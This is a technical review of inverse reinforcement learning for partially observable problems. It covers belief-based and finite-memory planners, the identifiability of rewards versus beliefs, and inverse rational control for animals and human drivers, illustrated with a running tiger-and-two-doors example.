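These figures somewhat overstate performance, because each uses the temperature that worked best on the changed problem. The best temperature also differed widely between problems, at about 1 for the tiger and 0.02 for the grid. The experiments tested only planning, not reward inference.

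### Newer planners that use beliefs

Point-based methods update every action at every stored belief, which is slow when there are many actions and impossible when actions are continuous. Kim and Kurniawati (2025), in *Partially Observable Reference Policy Programming*, and Liang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Think Fast and Far*, avoid this with a *reference policy* $\bar\pi$, a rough guess at sensible behaviour. The planner maximises reward minus a penalty for departing from the reference, and the solution is

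$$V(b)=\lambda\log\sum_a\bar\pi(a\mid b)\,e^{Q(b,a)/\lambda},\qquad \pi(a\mid b)\propto\bar\pi(a\mid b)\,e^{Q(b,a)/\lambda}.$$

With a uniform reference, this is the soft model with entropy measured relative to uniform choice. The sum is now an average over actions drawn from the reference, so the planner can estimate it from a sample. Liang and colleagues prove a convergence rate that depends on how many actions the planner samples, not how many exist. Their reference comes from a very fast motion planner that proposes whole sequences of actions. In simulated navigation and manipulation tasks, their planner plans up to 3,000 steps ahead with states of up to 35 dimensions. It succeeds more often than the other planners they tried, sometimes several times as often.

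Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the best policy under this penalty may differ from the ordinary optimum. That is a drawback for a robot, but a learner needs a soft policy anyway. For a learner, the problem is that the reference becomes part of the model of the demonstrator. If the reference already acts on the sound at the two doors 80 percent of the time, a demonstrator who acts on it 98.5 percent of the time appears to have a difference of 4.0 between the door weights, when the true difference is 6. Similarly, a motion planner that already heads for the goal would hide much of the demonstrator's desire to get there.

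Kim and Kurniawati reduce the dependence on the reference policy by using each new policy as the reference for the next. They bound the final error by an average of the errors across iterations instead of the largest one. Their planner beat existing ones on problems including a helicopter emergency in Corsica with about 150 planning steps. But the sequence converges to the ordinary optimal values, so the randomness that the learner needs disappears. A learner would have to keep the reference fixed, and then the error bound would no longer apply.

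*Neural Value Iteration* (You, Çakır and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different bottleneck, the size of each alpha vector. A vector has an entry for every hidden state, so even one takes a lot of memory and computation when there are millions of states. The paper replaces the vectors with neural networks and reports near-optimal solutions to problems that are too large for existing offline planners. The method relies on the piecewise linear value function of ordinary planning. Tangents to the soft value function are also linear, so a soft version of the method looks feasible.

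### Visitation counts instead of beliefs

Djeumou and colleagues describe behaviour by how often things happen. Let $\mu(s)$ be the expected number of visits to state $s$, with later visits discounted, and $\nu(s,a)$ the expected number of times the demonstrator takes action $a$ there. The visits have to balance:

$$\mu(s)=\mu_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a}P(s\mid s',a)\,\nu(s',a),\qquad \mu(s)=\sum_a\nu(s,a),$$

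where $\mu_0$ is the starting distribution. For a given reward, the forward problem is to maximise

$$\sum_{s,a}\Big(r_\theta(s,a)\,\nu(s,a)-\nu(s,a)\log\frac{\nu(s,a)}{\mu(s)}\Big).$$

The logarithmic term is the causal entropy $H(A\,\|\,S)$, which does not separate randomness due to sensor noise from randomness in the demonstrator's choice of actions. The objective is concave and the balance equations are linear, so the problem is convex up to this point. However, its solution is the policy of a demonstrator who sees the state.

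Djeumou and colleagues require the policy to choose actions based on observations rather than the hidden state. They do this by adding the constraint $\nu(s,a)=\mu(s)\sum_o P(o\mid s)\,\sigma(a\mid o)$, where $\mu$ and $\nu$ are the visitation counts of states and state-action pairs, and $\sigma$ is the policy on observations. The problem is nonconvex because the constraint multiplies two unknowns, $\mu$ and $\sigma$. Each pair of a hidden state and a memory state counts as one state, so going from one memory state to ten increases their maze problem from 17 states to 161.

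### Solving a sequence of linear programs

Their solver starts from a policy $\hat\sigma$ with visit counts $\hat\mu$ and replaces the product by its linear approximation:

$$\mu\,\sigma\;\approx\;\hat\mu\,\sigma+(\mu-\hat\mu)\,\hat\sigma.$$

The error is $(\mu-\hat\mu)(\sigma-\hat\sigma)$, which is small only if the solution changes little. Suppose the old solution visits a state 2 times and takes some action there with probability 0.5. If the new values are 2.2 and 0.55, the true count is 1.21 and the approximation gives 1.20. If they are 3 and 0.9, the true count is 2.7 and the approximation gives 2.3. The solver also linearises the entropy, so each step is a linear program, which existing software can solve quickly.

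The linearised equations may contradict the others, so Djeumou and colleagues add a *slack variable* to each one. The slack measures how far the equation is from holding, and the objective penalises it heavily. The penalty must apply to the absolute values of the slacks. The formula in the papers is a plain sum, but the slacks at each state add up to zero whenever the action probabilities add up to one, so the penalty would be zero even when the equations don't hold.

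A *trust region* limits how much the policy may change. Each new probability must lie between $\hat\sigma/\rho$ and $\hat\sigma\rho$. The 2021 paper by Djeumou and colleagues uses an initial $\rho$ of 1.01, so a probability of 0.5 must stay between 0.495 and 0.505.

In the final *verification step*, the solver discards the linear program's visit counts and keeps only its policy. It computes the policy's true visit counts from the balance equations, then uses them to compute the true objective. If the objective has improved, the solver accepts the policy and widens the trust region by a factor of 1.5. Otherwise, it returns to the old policy and narrows the region. Earlier methods of this kind skip this step and linearise around visit counts that may be impossible for any policy to produce, so their errors can build up.

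Djeumou and colleagues guarantee convergence to a local optimum under suitable regularity conditions. In general, they show only that the solver's limit points satisfy the first-order conditions, meaning that no small change improves the objective to first order, and the solver may oscillate between several such points. A saddle point also satisfies these conditions, and the coin-tossing policy of the forgetful person with the key is an example. The solver starts from exactly this uniform policy and would leave it only through a lucky choice among equally good solutions of the linear program.

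Local optima also affect the reward estimate. With a linear reward, the usual weight update is a descent direction on a convex function if the solver has found the best controller of the given size. If the solver has found only a local optimum, the update may not be a descent direction.

### Adding a task constraint

Demonstrations can be few and ambiguous, but the learner often already knows something about the task. Djeumou and colleagues let the learner state this knowledge in *linear temporal logic*, a language for describing the order of events with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". For example, the learner can require that, with probability at least 0.9, a robot stays off gravel until it reaches its goal.

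To handle such a statement, the solver combines the POMDP with an automaton that tracks progress on the task, and finds the states from which success is certain. The probability of success is the expected number of first arrivals at these states. A first arrival must count in full however late it occurs, so the solver needs a second set of visit counts without discounting. Another slack variable allows the success probability to fall below the required level with a penalty, so meeting that level is strongly preferred but not guaranteed.

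The constraint changes the meaning of the inferred reward. If the constraint already keeps the demonstrator away from traps, the reward weight on traps does not have to discourage entering them. The estimated reward then explains the behaviour only together with the constraint, and a robot that uses the weights alone in a new problem may walk into traps.

### The maze

The main test of inference uses a small maze, where an agent should reach the exit quickly without entering either of two trap cells. The agent slips 10 percent of the time, and the learner sees only which neighbouring cells have walls. The three reward features are for time, the exit and the traps. Djeumou and colleagues recorded ten runs from each of two simulated experts, one that saw the full state and one that had the learner's observations and 15 memory states. The researchers then measured the true reward that the learned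 policies earned.

Without a task constraint, switching to an expert with full observability reduced the reward of a memoryless learned policy by 57 percent and that of a policy with ten memory states by 18 percent. When the policy was required to avoid the traps with probability at least 0.9, the switch caused almost no loss. The first two results fit the theory, because averages under the learner's beliefs misrepresent an expert with extra information, and memory recovers some of that information.

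The third result is weaker evidence about inference than it seems. In a further experiment, Djeumou and colleagues used no demonstrations, kept the trap constraint, and added the true penalty for time. The resulting policy earned a reward of 47.83, the best possible with these observations. The constraint and one correct weight were therefore enough to solve the maze. In a harder game, where the player must slip past two guards, the method could not learn the task without the constraint.

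The experiments measure the reward of the learned policy, and not whether the estimated weights were right.

### Comparison with a belief-based solver

Djeumou and colleagues also compare their solver with SARSOP, a point-based planner, on the forward problem alone. Each solver had an hour per problem.

| Problem | States | Djeumou and colleagues | SARSOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, no memory | 17 | 39.24 in 0.1 s | 47.83 in 0.24 s |
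| Maze, three memory states | 49 | 44.98 in 0.6 s | – |
| Maze, ten memory states | 161 | 46.32 in 2.0 s | – |
| Rocks, no memory | 550 | 19.68 in 12 s | 19.83 in 0.05 s |
| Intercept, with slipping | 1,321 | 19.81 in 13 s | 19.81 in 81 s |
| Evade, small, with slipping | 2,081 | 96.79 in 26 s | 95.28 in 3,600 s |
| Avoid, large | 19,797 | 9.72 in 3,503 s | no policy |
| Evade, large | 36,361 | 94.97 in 3,600 s | no policy |

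SARSOP needs no separate memory states because its beliefs already summarize the history. On small problems, it is faster than the finite-memory solver and finds better policies. In the maze, the finite-memory solver does not quite match it even with ten memory states. On the two largest problems, only the finite-memory solver returned a policy, although it used the whole hour on the largest. The large games also need little memory. In Evade, a memoryless policy does about as well as one with full state information, which favours a solver that does not use beliefs.

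These times are for a single set of weights. A fitting loop with 100 updates at an hour each would take more than four days, though starting each run from the previous policy should shorten this.

Ziebart and colleagues had already formulated the problem with hidden states in a 2010 paper and tested it on vehicle diagnosis. Djeumou and colleagues cite that paper but incorrectly say that earlier maximum causal entropy methods assume full observation and apply only to MDPs. Djeumou and colleagues added a solver for much larger problems, explicit limits on memory, and the task constraints.

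### The simulated robot

The most realistic test uses a wheeled robot in a simulated village with roads, grass and gravel. A person drove it to a fixed destination ten times. The model has 3,350 states and 944 observations. The robot sees only four cells around itself and recognises the terrain correctly 90 percent of the time. The learner had to find weights for the three terrains, time and the destination.

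The learned policy avoided gravel only with a constraint to stay off it until the destination. Djeumou and colleagues report a 294 percent difference in total reward between the policies with and without the constraint. However, they chose the scoring reward themselves, with a weight of −30 on gravel, and the human driver often drove over gravel. The policy without the constraint may therefore have matched the driver more closely. The experiment shows that the constraint can correct poor demonstrations, which is useful for building a robot, but it does not show that the method recovers what a person wants.

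### Newer methods with limited memory

Later work improves the search for controllers but does not infer rewards. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding one controller that works in many possible environments. The method repeatedly finds the environment where the current controller does worst, then improves the controller there by gradient ascent, adjusting both its actions and its memory updates. In one example, wind blows an agent off course on a grid with an obstacle in one of three places. Using a controller with two memory states, the agent locates the obstacle and gets past it almost every time. The method scales to sets of more than a hundred thousand environments, again without a guarantee of a global optimum. It could help a learner who is unsure of the dynamics, but only if the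 demonstrator also planned for the worst case.

Kutay, Eryilmaz and Shroff (2026), in *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs*, reintroduce beliefs into a controller with limited memory. Each memory state in their controller, RECAP, stands for a representative belief. When an observation arrives, RECAP updates that belief by Bayes' rule, acts on the result, predicts the next belief and replaces it with one of the stored representative beliefs. On 11 test problems, RECAP earned more reward than other ways of summarising the history with the same amount of memory.

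Kutay and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the reward that any controller with a given number of memory states must lose. In their example, the demonstrator has to name its position on a circle of $K$ cells. At each step it learns either its exact position, with probability $q$, or only how far it has just moved. With $M$ memory states, where $M$ divides $K$, the smallest possible loss in discounted reward is

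$$\frac{\gamma(1-q)}{1-\gamma}\Big(1-\frac{M}{K}\Big).$$

With 8 cells, 4 memory states, $q=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the demonstrator loses at least 2.25 out of a possible 10.

Djeumou and colleagues leave the learner to choose how many memory states to assume, and this kind of bound could help with that choice. In the example, a demonstrator with 4 memory states can name the right cell at most 75 percent of the time on average after the first step, whatever its reward. If it names the right cell 90 percent of the time over many runs, it must have more than 4 memory states. A rate below 75 percent would not show whether it has more than 4, since it might have plenty of memory but a reward that gives it little reason to name the right cell.

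## Demonstrators whose observations or beliefs are unknown

The algorithms described so far fit a reward to a demonstrator whose beliefs the learner can reconstruct. To reconstruct them, the learner needs a log of everything the demonstrator saw and a correct model of how the demonstrator interpreted it. A mechanic's logbook may come close to providing this information. But nobody can record what an animal in a laboratory or a driver on a motorway senses, or how their brain interprets it.

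### A liking for listening

The simplest error is to credit the demonstrator with too much knowledge. In the two-door problem the demonstrator listens 71.5 percent of the time, because the sound helps it avoid the tiger. Listening itself has a reward of −0.5. Suppose the learner thinks that the demonstrator can see the tiger, keeps the correct door weights of 2 and −4, and fits only the weight on listening, $w$. Someone who sees the tiger faces exactly the same choice of door before and after listening. If that choice has soft value $V$, then

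$$P(\text{listen})=\frac{e^{w+V}}{e^{w+V}+e^{V}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-w}}.$$

To get 71.5 percent, $w$ has to be about +0.92, so the learner infers that the demonstrator is rewarded for listening when it is actually penalized. Fitting the door weights as well does not correct this. The weight on listening stays at 0.92, and the difference between the door weights falls from 6 to 1.06 because the demonstrator finds the safe door in only 74 percent of runs.

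The mistake leads to wrong predictions when conditions change. If the sound became pure noise, this learner would still predict a listening rate of 71.5 percent, while the real demonstrator's rate would drop to 38 percent. But a careful learner could detect the error in the original record. A demonstrator who sees the tiger should find the safe door equally often with and without listening, whereas the actual rates are 84 percent with listening and 50 percent without.

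In *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty*, Straub, Schultheis and colleagues (2023) produced the same mistake in a simulation. Their demonstrator moves around a room and senses its own position with an error that grows with its distance from a light. It only wants to end up at a target without much effort, but it visits the light first to find out where it is. The researchers generated 100 trajectories and fitted two models, both of which allowed for a desire to be near the light for its own sake. A maximum causal entropy model that conditions on the true state attributed the detour to this desire, although the desire's true weight was zero. Their own method, which accounts for the demonstrator's uncertainty, recovered a weight close to zero and nearly the right sensor noise.

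The true reward is unknown in real data, but we can still compare how well different models fit. Chang and colleagues reanalysed a well-known record of bus engine replacements. An earlier model treated mileage as the whole state. Their model adds a hidden engine condition, good or bad, which the operator infers from the mileage. The log-likelihood rose from −4,495 to −3,819, with eleven free parameters instead of six. Some of that gain comes from predicting the mileage, since the likelihood covers the observations as well as the decisions.

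The estimated reward changed too. For a bus with 300,000 miles, the new model gives a perceived maintenance cost of about \$28 a month in good condition and \$120 in bad. The old model had a single cost for both conditions. The figure for good condition is very uncertain, with a standard error as large as the estimate. On simulated data, where the true cost parameters were 0.2 and 1.2, the mileage-only model estimated a single value of 1.1.

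### When reward and belief produce the same choices

A learner who knows that the demonstrator cannot see the tiger may still be wrong about how far it trusts its ears. Call the difference between the two door weights the *stake*, and let $p$ be the demonstrator's belief that the tiger is on the side of the sound. Then

$$\log\frac{P(\text{open the opposite door})}{P(\text{open the door on the sound's side})}=\text{stake}\times(2p-1).$$

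The true stake of 6 and belief of 0.85 give 4.2, and so do a stake of 10.5 and a belief of 0.7, which would describe a demonstrator who fears the tiger more but trusts the sound less.

Listening is also equally attractive under both explanations, because in each a sound makes one door worth 2.1 more than before and the other worth 2.1 less. The two explanations match on every action probability in the problem, so no number of runs can distinguish them.

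A second sound can settle the question in principle. If it comes from the same side as the first, the belief rises from 0.85 to 0.970 in one case and from 0.7 to 0.845 in the other. The log-odds of choosing the right door are then 5.64 and 7.24, which correspond to one wrong door in about 280 choices and one in about 1,400. The learner would need to see on the order of a thousand such choices to tell the two cases apart.

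Weaker evidence makes different stakes much easier to tell apart. Suppose an experimenter tells the demonstrator that the tiger is on the left with probability 0.6, and the demonstrator believes this. The demonstrator opens the right door 77 percent of the time with a stake of 6 and 89 percent of the time with a stake of 10.5. A hundred trials would usually be enough to distinguish the two.

The same confusion arises with real drivers. In *An Active Inference Model of Car Following*, Wei, McDonald and colleagues (2023) fitted a model with hidden states to 1,254 recordings of cars following other cars on a Chinese highway, and called its parameters "fundamentally unidentifiable". For example, a driver who wants a short gap to the car in front and a driver who wants a longer gap but expects it to widen by itself may both hold the pedal steady.

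### What the learner can identify, and at what price

Rawat and Rust, in their August 2026 survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences and beliefs from choices, explain this problem by counting unknowns. Even when states are visible, a policy for 10 states and 3 actions supplies 20 independent numbers, while a demonstrator's beliefs about what each action leads to involve 270, not counting rewards. The learner therefore has to make assumptions, and papers differ mainly in which parts of the problem those assumptions cover.

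Economists most often assume *rational expectations*, which means that people's beliefs agree with the true probabilities. The learner can then estimate those probabilities from the record and treat the beliefs as known. The identification theorem of Chang and colleagues extends this to hidden states. It shows that the record determines the hidden dynamics and the remaining rewards if the learner knows:

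- how many hidden states there are;
- the demonstrator's starting belief;
- the discount factor;
- the distribution of the random extra rewards that make choices look noisy;
- the reward of one reference action in every state.

One can learn about states that nobody ever sees, as the two-door problem illustrates. If hearing is right 85 percent of the time, two sounds in a row come from the same side 74.5 percent of the time. At 70 percent accuracy, they would agree only 58 percent of the time. One can therefore estimate how accurate hearing is from how often consecutive sounds agree, even if nobody looks behind the doors.

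One alternative remains, because hearing that is right 15 percent of the time produces the same agreement. A demonstrator with this hearing who wanted to meet the tiger would behave identically. Distinguishing the two states requires something else, such as a starting belief that favours one side.

If the starting belief is unknown, Chang and colleagues can still find a set of possible estimates, which shrinks to the true values as the histories get longer. Not knowing the belief made little difference in their simulation, where the estimated replacement cost was 9.231 with the starting belief known and 9.230 without. This convergence depends on a hidden state that can change, as an engine's condition does. In the tiger problem, the tiger never moves, so someone who starts out certain that it is on the left will stay certain whatever they hear.

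The bigger assumption is that the demonstrator updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule with the true probabilities. We can tell from the agreement between sounds how good the demonstrator's hearing is, but not how good the demonstrator thinks it is. The difference between the stakes of 6 and 10.5 came from that belief.

Some methods make assumptions about demonstrators' beliefs without modelling those beliefs explicitly. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people who read fiction in instalments. Whether someone pays for the next chapter depends on what they expect from it. It's unclear how to specify that expectation, so the estimator uses the chapters that actually followed. In effect, it assumes that readers' expectations are right on average. To identify the rewards, the study also sets the payoff of quitting to zero. Rawat and Rust warn that if this kind of normalisation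 is wrong, the model can fit the behaviour perfectly and still mispredict what people do under a new policy.

One can also assume the reward and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust give the example of a 2025 study by Anderson and colleagues, which assumes that a professional tennis player gets 1 for winning a service game and 0 for losing it, and estimates what servers believe about their chances with each direction of serve. In the two-door problem, a learner who knew that the stake was 6 could calculate the belief of 0.85 from the log-odds of 4.2. But that stake is measured relative to the noise in the demonstrator's choices. The rules of tennis establish that a server wants to win, but not how large the reward for winning is relative to that noise. The tennis study also restricts the form that the beliefs can take.

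Wei and colleagues choose a compromise. They let the driver's assumed model differ from reality but reward it for predicting the recorded observations. The learner maximises

$$\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid b_t)+\lambda\sum_t\log P_\theta(o_t\mid h_{t-1},a_{t-1}).$$

The first term measures how well the parameters predict the driver's actions, and the second measures how realistic the driver's assumed model is. The researchers tried values of 0.2, 1 and 4 for the weight $\lambda$ and chose 1. Without the second term, the fit can produce a driver whose model of the road is so unrealistic that it crashes or does nothing.

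This picks an answer without showing that it is the right one. In the two-door problem with a single sound, all combinations of belief and stake that give log-odds of 4.2 predict the actions equally well, so any positive $\lambda$ makes the learner choose the combination with accurate beliefs. If the record shows where the tiger was, the learner chooses a belief of 0.85 and a stake of 6, even for a demonstrator whose belief was 0.7 and whose stake was 10.5.

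It is reasonable to guess that drivers with years of practice have roughly accurate beliefs. The fitted preferences are plausible, with a peak at equal speeds and a gap of 18 metres. The model predicted accelerations in the same lanes better than a standard traffic formula and two neural networks, though in other lanes it only matched the networks. These tests measured only how well the model predicted driving, so a model of a driver who wants a different gap and has different expectations could have passed them too.

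### Summing over observations that nobody recorded

Suppose next that the learner knows how the demonstrator forms beliefs but has no record of what it observed. The log gives the tiger's position and the demonstrator's actions, but not the sounds. The learner then has to consider every sound that the demonstrator might have heard and weight it by its probability. If the tiger is on the left and the demonstrator has listened, the probability that it opens the right door is

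$$0.85\times0.985+0.15\times0.015\approx0.840.$$

The first product is for a correctly heard sound and the second for a misheard one that the demonstrator then ignored.

A run of 40 steps with two possible observations at each step has about a trillion observation sequences, so one needs a shortcut for longer runs. Only the belief matters for the next action, and many sequences may lead to the same belief. Let $\alpha_t(b)$ be the probability of everything recorded before action $a_t$, together with the demonstrator's belief being $b$. If the states are on record, then

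$$\alpha_{t+1}(b')=\sum_b\alpha_t(b)\,\pi_\theta(a_t\mid b)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\sum_{o:\;b^{a_t,o}=b'}P(o\mid s_{t+1},a_t).$$

The last sum is over the observations that would update $b$ to $b'$. At the final step, summing $\alpha_T(b)\,\pi_\theta(a_T\mid b)$ over beliefs gives the likelihood of the run.

The probabilities $P$ in this formula describe what really happens, but the updated belief $b^{a_t,o}$ comes from the demonstrator's own model of the world, which may be wrong. A learner who fits a mistaken demonstrator has to keep the true model separate from the demonstrator's.

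The usual algorithm for such problems is *expectation-maximisation* (EM). It starts from a guess at the parameters and computes the probability of each possible observation sequence, given the record. It then finds new parameters that best fit the runs completed with these sequences, weighted by their probabilities, and repeats both steps. The likelihood never falls from one round to the next, but the algorithm may stop at a local maximum.

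If the demonstrator listened and then opened the tiger's door, it either misheard or heard correctly and chose badly. The probability that it misheard is 26 percent under a guessed stake of 1 and 92 percent under the true stake of 6. As the estimated stake rises over the rounds, EM assigns a higher probability to mishearing.

Missing observations make the estimate much less precise. With 72 runs in which the demonstrator listened, the rate of safe doors has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. This leaves 6 points of uncertainty about how often the demonstrator trusts the sound, compared with 1.4 points if the sounds were recorded. Without the recorded sounds, a stake of 3.7 would fit almost as well as 6.

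*Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow, 2019) avoids the sum by filling in the single most likely observation for each state. This is much faster and may do little harm if the demonstrator's senses are accurate. It would be a poor choice for the two doors, because the most likely sound always comes from the tiger's side. Every encounter with the tiger then counts as a decision to ignore a correct warning, and the estimated stake falls from 6 to 2.4.

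*Inverse Contextual Bandits* (2021) uses an even less complete record of a decision-maker who learns from experience which actions bring rewards. The dataset contains the situations and actions but not the rewards, so the method has to infer how the decision-maker's beliefs changed without the evidence that changed them. It does not require the changes to follow Bayes' rule.

### Inverse rational control

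Neuroscientists are particularly interested in demonstrators with false beliefs. Animals often do worse in experiments than they could, possibly because they have misunderstood the task. *Inverse rational control* assumes that the animal acts well according to its own model of the world, however mistaken, and estimates that model together with the reward.

In *Inverse Rational Control*, Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) developed the approach for a simulated animal that forages at two boxes. Food appears and disappears at random in each box, and a colour on the box roughly indicates whether it contains food. The animal can wait, walk between the boxes or press a button to open one. Walking and pressing each carry a penalty, and resting in the middle gives a small reward.

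The animal knows the structure of the task but has the wrong parameter values. For example, food appears in the first box with probability 0.15 per step, but the animal thinks the probability is 0.2. The learner sees the colours, the food obtained and the actions over 5,000 steps. Wu and colleagues divide the possible beliefs about each box into a limited number of bins, allow some random drift between neighbouring bins, and use EM to sum over the beliefs the animal may have held.

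Their policy is a softmax over values that leave out the entropy bonus. The animal allows for its own future mistakes but does not value randomness in itself. Leaving out the bonus barely changes behaviour in the two-door problem, so the two kinds of model can be hard to tell apart.

The estimated parameters were close to the true ones, but their errors were related. The fitted animal expected food to appear more often and vanish less often than the original animal did, which alone would have made it press the button more. A higher estimated cost of pressing cancelled this effect, so an animal simulated with the estimated parameters behaved almost like the original.

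A shorter paper on the same method, Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), *Inverse POMDP*, gives figures for a version with two identical boxes and no colours:

| Parameter | True | Estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Food appears, box 1 | 0.10 | 0.123 |
| Food appears, box 2 | 0.10 | 0.126 |
| Cost of walking | 0.20 | 0.208 |
| Cost of pressing the button | 0.30 | 0.442 |

The estimated cost of pressing the button is 47 percent too high. Wu and colleagues attribute the discrepancies to limited data and expect them to shrink with more. They are probably right for this task, where the learner can compare when the animal walks, when it presses the button and what it finds. But 5,000 steps is a fair amount of data for so few parameters, and the error is in the direction in which changes in reward and belief offset each other.

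Bins are impractical when positions, speeds and actions are continuous. Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020) use a task called "catching fireflies" in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, which has the same title as the paper by Daptardar and colleagues. A target flashes briefly on the ground in virtual reality, and the animal steers towards where it was. There are no landmarks, so the animal has to work out its position from the apparent motion of the ground, which it perceives with some noise. It gets a reward if it stops close enough to the target.

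Kwon and colleagues represent the belief with an extended Kalman filter, which keeps a Gaussian estimate of the position even though the movements are nonlinear. To avoid solving the forward problem again for every guess at the parameters, they train one neural network to act, with the demonstrator's reward and assumed model among its inputs. They draw new parameters for every training episode, so the trained network can immediately supply an approximate policy for any guess. To sum over the unrecorded perceptions, they draw 50 possible sequences in each round of EM.

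From 500 simulated trajectories of 5 to 15 steps each, the method recovered parameters close to the true ones. Real subjects repeat the task hundreds of times, so an animal can produce that much data. There was no rival method to compare with. The simulated animals also came from the same family of models that the learner searched, so the experiment does not show what happens when an animal misunderstands the task in a way the family does not include. Daptardar and colleagues say of their own version of the method that a good fit does not imply that the animal's policy belongs to the model class.

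The firefly model also uses a single parameter for both how noisy the animal's senses are and how noisy the animal believes they are. It therefore cannot describe an animal that trusts its senses too much or too little. Someone at the two doors who hears correctly 85 percent of the time but believes the figure is 70 percent is an example of too little trust.

### Noise in the senses and noise in the choice

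Kwon and colleagues assume that the animal always takes the best action for its current belief, so any variation in its behaviour must come from its perceptions and the world. In the fully observed maximum causal entropy model, by contrast, all the variation comes from the choice of action. Straub and colleagues object to this because variability in people and animals has several distinct sources, including noise in the senses and muscles, which scientists can often measure separately. They add that methods based on matching features cannot easily estimate anything except the reward.

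The objection has force, because errors of hearing and errors of choice can look the same while implying very different rewards. Suppose again that the sounds at the two doors are not on record, and that the demonstrator knows how good its own hearing is. Each row of this table predicts that it listens 71.5 percent of the time and then finds the safe door 84 percent of the time:

| Hearing is right | Demonstrator trusts the sound | Stake | Weight on listening |
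|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 98.5% | 6.0 | −0.50 |
| 95% | 87.7% | 2.2 | +0.50 |
| 100% | 84.0% | 1.7 | +0.61 |

The first row gives the true values. In the last row, all the mistakes are errors of choice. The demonstrator then seems not to mind the tiger much, which leaves it little practical reason to listen. To explain why it listens anyway, the learner has to infer that it likes listening.

The method of Straub and colleagues allows for both kinds of noise. It adapts the recursion over beliefs above to the case where the learner also has no record of the actions, such as muscle forces, and has data only on the resulting movement. The learner keeps a Gaussian distribution over what the demonstrator might currently believe. At each step it predicts the next state and belief together, compares the predicted state with the recorded one, and corrects the distribution. To keep the calculation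 simple, it approximates the nonlinear dynamics with linear ones near the recorded path. One pass through the data then gives an approximate likelihood.

Straub and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks. For each task, they drew 100 sets of parameters, simulated 50 trajectories per set, and estimated the penalties for effort and for still moving at the end, along with the motor and sensory noise. The baseline was a causal entropy model without partial observability. The table gives the median relative error, so 0.11 means a typical estimate was 11 percent off.

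| Task | Straub and colleagues | Causal entropy baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching with an arm | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| Navigation | 0.31 | 1.99 |
| Pendulum | 0.12 | 2.21 |
| Cart and pole | 0.41 | 3.82 |

The differences are large, but the comparison favours the new method because the simulated demonstrators had sensory noise, which the baseline cannot represent, and because the baseline had to work with estimated actions. When Straub and colleagues gave the baseline the true actions, it still estimated the noise badly.

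They acknowledge that the approximation is likely to fail when beliefs have more than one peak. In the two-door problem, for example, a Gaussian belief about the tiger's location would be centred on the wall between the doors.

A defender of maximum causal entropy can reply that the baseline is wrong to use $H(A\,\|\,S)$, which conditions on states and so treats sensor noise as part of the demonstrator's choice. The hidden-state model instead maximises $H(A\,\|\,O)$, which conditions on observations. If the sounds are recorded, a misheard sound is an ordinary observation and adds no randomness to the policy. If not, the learner can sum over the possible sounds and keep the same policy. Straub and colleagues do something very close to this, since their demonstrator has a causal entropy policy that acts on its belief. Their evidence therefore counts against fitting the fully observed model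 to demonstrators who can't see the state, and supports a version of causal entropy that accounts for hidden states.

One could also dispute what the randomness represents. Economists interpret it as the effect of factors the researcher cannot observe, as do Rawat and Rust. Under this interpretation, the model does not specify where in the nervous system the noise arises.

This is of limited help, because the economists' derivation requires the private influences to be drawn independently at each step and to carry no information about the hidden state. A misheard sound breaks both conditions, because it keeps affecting the demonstrator's belief at later steps and is evidence about the tiger, though misleading.

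Rawat and Rust mention another derivation of the softmax formula, by Matějka and McKay in 2015, in which imperfect perception produces what looks like a noisy policy. It assumes that people can gather information about their options but incur a penalty, measured by entropy, for doing so. Their best strategy is then to stay partly ignorant, and the resulting choices follow the formula. The result covers a single choice, and Rawat and Rust note that a sequence of choices would require a model that tracks how beliefs develop.

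Errors in hearing and errors in choice also produce different patterns over a sequence of decisions. Suppose the demonstrator hears one sound and then bets twice on the tiger's position, without learning the result of the first bet. If it hears correctly 85 percent of the time and follows what it heard in 98.5 percent of bets, it gets both bets wrong in 14.6 percent of runs, because a misheard sound usually makes both wrong. If it hears perfectly and all its errors are in choosing, it gets both wrong in only 2.6 percent of runs. Either way, it gets any single bet wrong 16 percent of the time, so a learner that has not recorded the sounds needs repeated decisions based on the same evidence to tell the two kinds of error apart.

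## How other methods for hidden states compare

The soft model assumes that the demonstrator makes mistakes, but serious ones less often than minor ones. Some other methods assume that the demonstrator makes no mistakes. Others do not model its senses, or copy its behaviour without inferring a reward.

### Constraints from a known controller

Choi and Kim assume that the demonstrator's policy is exactly optimal. In their first setting, the learner is also given the policy as a finite-state controller. This is realistic when people wrote the policy down. For example, a company may have a telephone dialogue system with hand-written rules and want to know what reward those rules maximize.

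Such a controller takes one fixed action in each memory state, and the next observation determines the next memory state. The controller's expected total reward is linear in the unknown reward, so the condition that an alternative policy does no better is a linear inequality, as in Ng and Russell's method for visible states. But with hidden states there are infinitely many alternative policies and infinitely many beliefs at which to compare them.

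Choi and Kim check only beliefs that the controller reaches, and they give three ways to choose the alternatives. Let the controller have $n$ memory states, $k$ actions, and $m$ observations.

- **One-step deviations.** In some memory state the demonstrator takes any action, moves to any existing memory state after each observation, and follows the controller from then on. This gives $n\,k\,n^m$ alternatives.
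- **Dynamic programming update.** The learner builds each deviation once, instead of once for every memory state it might replace, which leaves $k\,n^m$. Hansen proved in 1998 that if a controller is not optimal, this update improves it at some belief.
- **Witness theorem.** By a result of Kaelbling and colleagues, the learner can change the next memory state for one observation at a time. If the controller uses every action, at most $n^2m$ alternatives remain.

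The savings are large when there are many observations. This table gives the number of alternatives and the running time on five standard problems:

| Problem | One-step deviations | Dynamic programming | Witness theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 375 (0.07 s) | 75 (0.04 s) | 39 (0.03 s) |
| Four-cell corridor | 54 (0.02 s) | 18 (0.02 s) | 12 (0.02 s) |
| 5×5 grid | 4,096 (78 s) | 2,048 (3.0 s) | 1,044 (1.5 s) |
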